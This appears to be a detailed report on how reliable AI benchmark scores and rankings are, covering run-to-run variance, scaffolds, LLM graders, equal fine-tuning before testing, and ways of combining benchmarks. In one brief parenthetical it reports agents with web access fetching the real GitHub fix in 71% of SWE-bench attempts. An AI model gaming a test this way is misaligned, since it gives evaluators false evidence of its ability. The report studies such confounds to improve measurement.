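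Detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs, and a gain of 1 point takes about 36, according to a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). Testers also can't count repeated runs as new questions. Five runs of 100 questions still cover only 100 questions, and a formula that treats them as 500 underestimates the error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing scores, cites work in which allowing for related results more than tripled the standard error.

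### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold (which it calls the harness) often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models in one standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

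Most comparisons of this sort rely on single runs, so part of the difference could be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing control by running the same scaffold again. They put seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent, with no web access. (In early runs with web access, agents had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models.)

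Liu and Han tested models with different scaffolds on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the median comparison, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the test with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. They also ran four of the models on about 445 other tasks and could show that eight of the 12 differences between scaffolds were no larger than 5 points, and no scaffold consistently scored highest.

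A single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. A tester who had only the second run would have attributed that gap to the scaffold. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that two scaffolds using a Qwen model solved almost the same number of issues out of 413, but each solved dozens that the other missed. At the rates Liu and Han measured, rerunning one scaffold would change roughly 25 to 54 outcomes, so these differences don't show that the scaffolds are good at different tasks.

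Some differences between scaffolds are too large to be chance. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 ten times in each of two scaffolds, and it averaged 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode scaffold than in the other two they tested, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed.

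Reasoning settings may also interact with the scaffold. Turning off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds. However, the test had only 45 tasks, so the 11-point drop is a difference of just five tasks.

The largest effects seem to arise when a scaffold fits a model or a benchmark badly. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. On another benchmark they cite, Agents' Last Exam, scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across 12 models with the same scaffold. This counts against the general claim that scaffolds matter more than models, but it doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, who limit their claim to leading models of similar ability. Their demand for disclosure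 is justified either way, because readers can't tell from a score whether the scaffold suited the model.

Scaffolds have a clearer effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han's most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest and brought no detectable gain. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points. Wasted tokens can cause failures when the budget is tight. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens of text at a time. A scaffold that shortened old material and stepped in when work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

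### Language models as graders

Using a language model as the grader adds a second source of randomness. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged grader on the same answers to Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests. The outcome changed for 21.2% of the requests, but the total score moved by only about a point because most changes cancelled out. Asking the grader for only a label lowered the total score by 4.09 points. More repetitions would have reduced the random variation but not this drop.

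The choice of grader can affect a score more than the grader's instructions do. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten reasoning models as graders. Most were reliable on average when they rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, but the choice of grading model was still the largest source of variation. On a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance to the panel of graders and less than 0.5% to prompt wording.

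Standard errors normally leave out the variation that comes from the choice of grader and prompt. In Messing's safety and political applications, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included it. If a published margin of plus or minus 2 points were too small by the same proportion, the correct margin would be about plus or minus 4 to 7. Adding test items makes the problem worse, because the published margin shrinks while the grader's bias stays the same.

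Companies also retire the models that testers use as graders. *CARE-MH* (2026) replaced the discontinued graders of a mental-health benchmark with newer models from the same GPT and Gemini families. The newer graders consistently gave lower scores to identical answers, so the same chatbot would score lower if tested after the replacement.

A single run may be nearly useless when the agent and the grader both vary between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one set-up 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of tool use, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The grader writes new criteria for each task every time, so part of the spread comes from judging the runs by different standards. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, slightly more than the 4.7 points expected if each task were passed or failed independently with the same probability.

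### What testers report, and whether others can repeat it

Of the 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024 reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Practice since then has been uneven. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, ran each model once per task and states that this design can't separate capability from variation between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) did better by running every task five times, publishing separate intervals for the choice of tasks and for variation between runs, and using paired tests to compare models.

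Model releases often omit the same information. Bjarnason and colleagues say that a single run per task is standard in research papers, model releases and leaderboards, and that authors too rarely state the number of runs. Meta did publish 95% intervals for Llama 3, but Wang points out that these intervals treat the models' scores as independent and so miss many real differences. The number of items can also vary. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

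Outside testers can reproduce some published scores. Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match independent runs, even though public harnesses use different prompts and default temperatures for it. Scores on agent benchmarks are harder to reproduce, as the result for R1-0528 showed. Zhang and colleagues also report that Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent scaffold and 72% to 75% in the scaffold of its developer, xAI. On these benchmarks, an outside tester has usually tested a different agent, so a failure to match the developer's score doesn't mean that the developer misreported it.

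Two test runs can produce the same total score even when the results contain errors. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which presents a shared format and public collection for test results, reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, and compared the results item by item. On one benchmark, the official records for the Pythia model contained blank answers with scores of zero, while the rerun produced real answers and low scores. On another, the two runs used different examples despite having the same test setup.

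### Identical conditions or each model at its best

Shared harnesses remove many accidental differences. Epoch AI runs its tests on a common system called Inspect and documents the settings. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, puts every model in the same command-line scaffold. But identical settings aren't always fair. RedSage-Bench stopped every model at the first line break, so the one model that reasoned before answering was cut off before it gave its answer. Rerunning the test with the same settings would have produced the same wrong score, so independent reruns are most useful when the second tester also checks the settings.

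If testers publish their transcripts, other researchers can apply a new extraction rule or grader to the same answers, which isolates the effect of grading. But publishing the transcripts of a private test would reveal its questions.

Reporting standards can draw attention to suspicious results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) flags any model whose scores on a benchmark differ by more than 5% of the scale between set-ups or between testers. This rule catches large errors, but the threshold is the same however many items a test has. Epoch AI's range of 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond would be flagged, although chance could explain it. A gap of 4 points on a test with thousands of items would not be flagged, although chance is less likely to explain it.

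Testers also need to disclose their hardware and token limits. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher cut-off, set close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance.

Even with full disclosure, testers have to choose between a common scaffold and the best one for each model. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, since adapting it to each model encourages tuning for the test. To find out what the most capable systems can do, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues accept a common scaffold but warn that the ranking holds only for that scaffold. They would also accept testing several models in each of several scaffolds, which shows whether the ranking changes with the scaffold but multiplies the cost.

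The right choice of scaffold depends on what the test is for. A company that has already chosen a scaffold should test every model in it. A safety team that wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous should look for the best scaffold, because a poor one could hide the ability. That team also has to set a budget for tokens, time and attempts, since a model's best score can keep rising with more attempts.

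## Can rankings be trusted when the scores themselves cannot?

Two testers can get different scores for the same models and still agree on which model is best. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt bases his case for repairing benchmarks on this possibility. Quanta Magazine reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), Hardt asks how benchmarks drove progress in AI when researchers ignored the statistical rules for using them. The rules called for locking the test data away, but researchers put it online and competed on the same items for years.

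Hardt argues that a benchmark's scores don't carry over to new data but its rankings do, and that researchers mainly need the rankings. With language models, the rankings become unreliable because developers prepare their models for the tests to different degrees. If that is the main problem, testers can make the rankings reliable again by giving every model the same preparation.

### Rankings that survived new data

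In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether scores and rankings carry over to new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They built each new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions. Then they ran models from a decade of research on the old and new tests. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test.

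Chance could not explain the drop, because a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. Another suspect was tuning, since researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test images. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost the least. On ImageNet, the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

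A model with 80% on the old test would get about 69% on the new one, and a model with 60% would get about 46%, so the better model's lead would grow slightly, from 20 points to about 23. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, models scored almost the same as on the old test. The scores therefore depended heavily on how people had selected the images.

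The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, but it stayed in 64th place. The first-placed model dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new test. Even in this favourable case, the ranking did not reliably order models with similar scores.

Rankings also carried over between benchmarks. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A harder test was ImageNot, a set of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. Researchers trained the main network architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

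But the ImageNot experiment compared network designs, because every network learned from the same new images. Language model rankings compare trained models, each with its own training data. Rankings of trained models can be less stable, even in computer vision. *LOVM* (2023), which tests ways of choosing a vision model from a description of the task, found that ranking models by their ImageNet scores did not capture how their order changed from one dataset to another.

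### What unequal preparation does to comparisons

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines a broad form of benchmark-targeted training called "training on the test task", in which developers use knowledge of the tests in training without using the test items. They may add solved instructions to the pre-training text, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the mix of training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became common.

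The study covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To compare the groups fairly, they allowed for pre-training compute, the number of calculations used in training, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They fitted this equation to the scores:

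A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is compute and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes the threshold c, then rises at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the advantage of being newer at equal compute.

The newer models' advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it further on a small, specific dataset) and tested it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and the gap almost disappeared.

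The next experiment shows why better general knowledge is unlikely to explain the lead on MMLU. A harness can present a question in two ways. In the "cloze" format, it compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, as EleutherAI's early version of MMLU did. In the multiple-choice format, it lists the options and the model answers with a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the models the same questions from ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) in both formats.

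| Benchmark and format | Difference between newer and older models, as released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 points | not reported |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 points | not reported |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

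The newer models led clearly only when they had to pick a letter. On MMLU, their lead also disappeared in the cloze format. If they had known more or had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats, so they were mostly better at multiple-choice tests.

The researchers also created the advantage on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the larger older models, which they compared with the older models as released. At equal pre-training compute, the fine-tuned group led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the gaps between the old and new models. After the researchers trained both groups further on the same data, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

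Unequal preparation for a benchmark can make one model family look much better than another. As released, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 models at equal compute, and every model in the research family Pythia scored no better than chance. After equal fine-tuning, the three families followed much the same trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared the best accuracy available at each level of compute before and after November 2023, and found that equal fine-tuning reduced the apparent improvement to between a fifth and a sixth of its original size.

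The case is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) notes that the MMLU training questions are mostly about reading comprehension, so they can teach the format but few of the facts that MMLU tests. The 600,000 mathematics problems used for GSM8K, however, also teach mathematics. The older models' gains on GSM8K show that they could learn what the newer models could already do, but they don't show that the newer models were no better at mathematics when released. Someone who used a newer model without further training had the benefit of those 19 points.

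Progress per unit of training compute is also only one kind of progress. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but is about nine times as large. The two are equal by the study's measure, but the smaller model takes much less compute to run.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models perform at chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. Emergence worries forecasters because they can't use tests of small models to predict which abilities larger ones will have.

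Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning the older models on 64,000 examples lowered the training compute at which they began to beat chance on MMLU from about 10²² calculations, roughly that of Pythia 6.9B, to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly that of Pythia 410M. A line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after.

On MMLU, the jump in scores remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which takes account of the probability a model gives to each option. This is evidence against other researchers' view that emergence resulted from measuring accuracy, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. More likely, the small models could not handle the format, so their scores did not reflect what they knew. A forecaster could therefore learn more from small models by fine-tuning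 them first. This only works for abilities with suitable training data, and the study tested question answering and mathematics, not the long tasks that agents carry out.

### Giving every model the same training

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this adjustment into a general procedure and asked whether it makes benchmarks agree. Train-before-test works as follows:

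1. The tester takes a benchmark that has training questions as well as test questions, and sets some of the training questions aside for validation.
2. The tester trains a copy of every model on the rest. Zhang and colleagues used up to 50,000 questions, went through them five times, and tried three learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model.
3. For each model, the tester keeps the version that does best on the validation questions.
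4. The tester runs those versions on the test questions and ranks them.
5. For the next benchmark, the tester starts again from the original models.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. To save memory, they trained small sets of added weights instead of whole models. They also tested every model as released, which they call direct evaluation.

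They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. The benchmarks agree on five of the six pairs of models and disagree only about A and B, so Kendall's tau (τ) is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is 83% here. Two random rankings would agree on about 50% of pairs.

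The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 with train-before-test. Ignoring ties, this means the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. The 61 models make 1,830 pairs, so two typical benchmarks would disagree on roughly 440 of them before the training and 220 after it.

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Its agreement with CommonsenseQA, another test of common sense, fell from a tau of 0.72 to 0.59. The largest gains were on benchmarks that had looked like outliers. The average tau between NQ-Open, in which models answer factual questions without multiple-choice options, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

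Picking the benchmark closest to one's own task, a common reply to conflicting rankings, does not always resolve the conflict. The study's two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed only slightly better than average under direct evaluation, with a tau of 0.55, but reached 0.84 after equal training. A company looking for a good mathematics model to adapt could have got quite different answers from the two.

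The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training. But they also left out one whose direct ranking ran opposite to almost all the others, and keeping it would have made direct evaluation look worse.

Putting five solved examples in each prompt gives part of the benefit of fine-tuning without any training. This raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.61. Unlike fine-tuning, it also works with closed models.

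Heavy training on the same data might itself create the agreement, in which case the rankings would show only how models respond to that training. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured each model's loss on Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and StackExchange questions from 2025, all newer than any model in the study. They left out Google's Gemma models because the harness measured their loss incorrectly. For base models, the ranking by loss before any fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after it, meaning that they agreed on the order of 89% of pairs. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning revealed differences that already existed. For models that had been through post-training, tau was only 0.51, so testers can't use loss as a shortcut for ranking the assistants that most people use.

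### How much of the agreement comes from size

Zhang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the table of scores. The first component is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It explained 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after equal training. Among the Qwen models alone, it explained 93%.

A model's position on this factor rises with its pre-training compute. The smallest model in the study has 70 million parameters and the largest has 14 billion, and almost any test can tell those two apart. Most buyers want to compare models of similar size. The study's appendix reports agreement within narrower groups:

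| Models compared | Tau, direct evaluation | Tau, train-before-test | Pairs in the same order after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Pythia family, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.88 | 94% |
| Yi family, 6 to 9 billion | 0.25 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 2 to 3 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.70 | 85% |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 | 72% |

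The Pythia models differ greatly in size but received equal training, and the benchmarks rank them in nearly the same order. The benchmarks rank the Yi models in different orders, even though those models took similar amounts of compute. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks rank 64% of pairs the same way, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because comparing models of one size removes the main difference between them. Some of these models may also be practically equal, in which case small errors decide their order. Counting statistically insignificant differences as ties raised overall agreement under direct evaluation from 0.52 to 0.58 and barely changed it after training. However, this correction covers only the full set of models. Each size group may contain as few as five models, which makes its figures imprecise.

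Either explanation limits what a buyer can learn. If two models of the same size are practically equal, their ranking means little. If they have different strengths, one test can't show which is better for another task. Equal training increased agreement in every size group, so it removes some of the confusion, but the headline figure of 88% greatly overstates how well one benchmark can help a buyer choose between closely matched models.

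### Preparation from one labelled example

Train-before-test needs training questions, and many newer benchmarks have none. A tester could also change a model's apparent potential by choosing different training data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

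Their alternative, test-time RL alignment, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model trains on a single question with a known answer and is rewarded for correct answers, which mainly teaches it the format. In the second, it trains on the test questions without the answer key. It answers each question 32 times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

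Suppose a test asks how far a train travels in three hours at 60 miles per hour. If 20 of the model's 32 attempts give 180 miles, the software rewards those 20, and the model becomes more likely to give that answer. If most attempts gave 20 miles, the software would reward that wrong answer instead. The method can therefore make a model more consistent, but it can do little to teach the model anything it could not already do.

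Wang and Heckel checked whether aligning models on test questions, without the answers, overfits them to those questions. They aligned models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not simply learned the particular questions they were aligned on.

The main experiment compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions scored 27 points higher on average in published results. After Wang and Heckel aligned all the models, most of the gap disappeared, and the base model beat several of the trained versions. Versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage, so the procedure doesn't simply make all models equal.

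The 27-point figure mixes different set-ups, because the "before" scores come from other researchers' papers and the "after" scores from Wang and Heckel's own runs. Results for a small Llama model suggest that this is a minor problem. Its base version went from 0.6% on MATH-500 to 40.5%, while a version trained to reason went from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap between them shrank by 44 points, only 4 of which came from the trained version's lower score. The base version's jump also suggests that it had mostly failed to produce answers in a form the grader accepted, since it could hardly have learned that much mathematics from majority voting.

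These results are a good reason to doubt published claims that a training method improves reasoning when the only evidence is a comparison with an untrained base model. The training still has value, because a user who wants correct answers from the model as released is better off with the version that scores 50.0% than with the one that scores 0.6%.

Wang and Heckel also tried the method on a medical benchmark in which models choose among four diagnoses based on patient records. The method used four labelled cases, one per diagnosis. Google's Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, below chance, to 42.3%, and the medical model MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%. The first stage was essential. When they skipped it for one Qwen model, the model answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because answers that matched each other were enough to earn the reward.

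In a timing test with a small model on GSM8K, alignment took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long. Alignment does not suit programming because correct programs can look quite different, so a majority vote may find no matching answers to count. Wang and Heckel have not yet tried it on agents.

### Where equal training has not been tested

The evidence for train-before-test comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, all released before 2025. The models that lead current benchmarks are much larger, most have had extensive reinforcement learning, and many are closed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, but argue that this is the companies' fault. That may be fair, but it doesn't help a buyer choosing between two closed models now.

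The benchmarks are narrow as well. In 22 of the 24, the harness scored the model's probabilities for a few fixed answers, and only NQ-Open and GSM8K required the model to write its own. Seven of the 24 come from GLUE, which models mastered years ago. None involves an agent using tools, so the study can't show that the same ranking would hold on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench.

Some evidence suggests that rankings carry over poorly to open-ended work. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and the scores of the same models' post-trained versions on HealthBench, a test of written answers to health questions. This doesn't refute train-before-test, because the multiple-choice scores came from direct evaluation. To test the method itself, researchers would need to give every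 model the same practice on MMLU and see whether the new ranking predicts HealthBench scores better.

Open-ended tests also need graders, and equal training doesn't make a grader more reliable. Hardt warns that language models used as judges are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct for this with a few human judgments, but when the model being graded is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

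Practice on the training questions evens out differences in how familiar models are with a task, but a model that has memorised the test answers keeps that advantage. Testers would therefore still need to check for leaked answers, as in ERNIE's case.

### Whether an agreed ranking measures capability

Zhang and colleagues measure "model potential", meaning what a model can achieve after adaptation, and they recommend reporting it alongside direct evaluation. The two measures can favor different models. Suppose model A scores 80% as released and 82% after adaptation, while model B scores 70% and then 88%. A company that plans to fine-tune the model on thousands of its own documents should start with B, while someone who wants an assistant to use today should choose A. For a safety team assessing a model that anyone can download and retrain, potential is the more relevant measure, because a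 low score as released may reflect only a lack of adaptation.

Of the three claims behind a universal metric, equal training most strongly supports comparability, because it removes one major reason for misleading differences between models. It also supports the transfer of rankings, at least between short tests with fixed answers and between models of very different sizes. The claim about capability needs further evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish three inferences that a benchmark might support: to more items of the same kind, to other problems, and to the general ability behind them. Agreement among 24 benchmarks is evidence for the second inference within the range of those benchmarks, but it doesn't establish the third, because all 24 could miss the same part of that general ability.

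A ranking also cannot show whether the best model is good enough for a job, even if the benchmarks agree closely. In Wang and Heckel's medical test, the informative comparison was between models and doctors, and two aligned Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did about as well as the doctors. But the test covered only four possible diagnoses and supplied all the relevant information in advance. Doctors normally have to decide which examinations and tests to order, and Wang and Heckel did not test the models on this.

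## Can many benchmarks be combined into one measure of general capability?

A benchmark covers a limited range of tasks, so people who want a single number for general capability usually combine many benchmarks. The number depends on which tests they choose and how they combine them. Some researchers doubt that any choice of tests could measure general capability well enough.

### Can a sample of tasks stand for general ability?

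*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues, compares tests of "language understanding" and "visual understanding" to the museum in the Sesame Street storybook that inspired its title. The museum claims to hold everything in the world. It has one room for carrots and another for things that can tickle you, and its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that the makers of these tests collected tasks that were easy to obtain instead of using a theory of the ability to choose them. Nobody can therefore say how much of the ability the tests cover, and adding more tests doesn't solve the problem.

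The objection also applies to narrower abilities, because benchmarks that seem to measure the same capability don't always rank models in the same order (Diddee et al., 2026, cited in Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, 2026).

*Measuring what Matters*, in which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences, shows how benchmark makers deal with the problem in practice. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 41% had a widely accepted one. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. Deliberate selection from a defined range can also be sound, and 55.2% used it at least partly, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half gave any evidence of construct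 validity, and few used statistical tests.

The choice of items can change what a score means. The AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out many benchmarks released by companies. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Most of the faults they found can be fixed. For example, a benchmark maker can define "school arithmetic problems" and sample them well, and the reviewers accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are more cautious about using it to measure "logical reasoning", and inferring general capability from it would be a much larger step.

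One reply is that a measure can be useful without covering everything, and Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the organisation's index of general capability to an IQ test. An IQ test includes few of the things people do, so its usefulness depends on how well it predicts performance on tasks it leaves out, and the same is true of an index of benchmarks.

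Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested whether models' scores on some tasks predict their scores on another, using the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of short reasoning puzzles. Kearns summarised each model's scores on 18 tasks as five numbers, used them to predict its score on the remaining task, and repeated this for every task. To make the test harder, Kearns fitted each prediction rule to the lowest 80% of scores and tested it on the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 or 1.47, depending on the method of summarising, compared with 3.56 for predictions from the number of parameters alone. Both methods predicted scores better than parameter count did on all 19 tasks. A summary of some tests can therefore predict scores on another test well, though all the tests here were multiple-choice puzzles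 from one collection.

### Averages and votes

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average their scores, but this gives more influence to tests on which scores vary more. If models range from 20% to 90% on one test and from 70% to 75% on another, the first test largely determines the ranking.

A benchmark maker can avoid this by using only the order of the models on each test. HELM, for example, ranks models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another model on a test. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat this kind of ranking as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied voting rules to several benchmarks in *Vote'n'Rank* and found them more robust than the average.

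But ranks can make the result depend on irrelevant models. Suppose that A beats B on two tests and B beats A on the third. Then someone adds two weaker models, C and D:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 50 | 66.7 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 75 | 66 | 56 | 65.7 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 54 | 43.0 | – | 2.67 |
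| D | 35 | 30 | 52 | 39.0 | – | 3.67 |

A lower mean rank is better, so A leads at first. C and D are far behind on the first two tests but fall between B and A on the third, so A drops from second to fourth on that test. B now leads overall, although A's and B's scores have not changed. B's developer could cause this by entering two weak models of its own. Ranking by mean score would keep A ahead.

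A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 shows that changing the voting rule can't remove every such problem. With three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet these conditions:

- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how the voters rank those two.

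Mean rank breaks the last condition. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies it but can produce a circle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example from HELM's results for MMLU's formal logic questions, with one vote each for accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so there is no overall winner. They found such circles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects when they searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures. With mean ranks, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. These cases are unusually difficult because accuracy often conflicts with speed, whereas two accuracy tests would normally agree more.

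Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real rankings are often more orderly. For example, majority voting works if the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In *Beyond Arrow*, 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures met this condition in every MMLU subject.

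A different weakness of averages is that they depend on how much each test counts. Zhang and Hardt measured this by replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. If they randomise half the answers, the models should keep their order on that test, but the gaps between them shrink by half, so the test counts half as much in the average. They then searched for the mixture of random answers that changed the overall ranking most.

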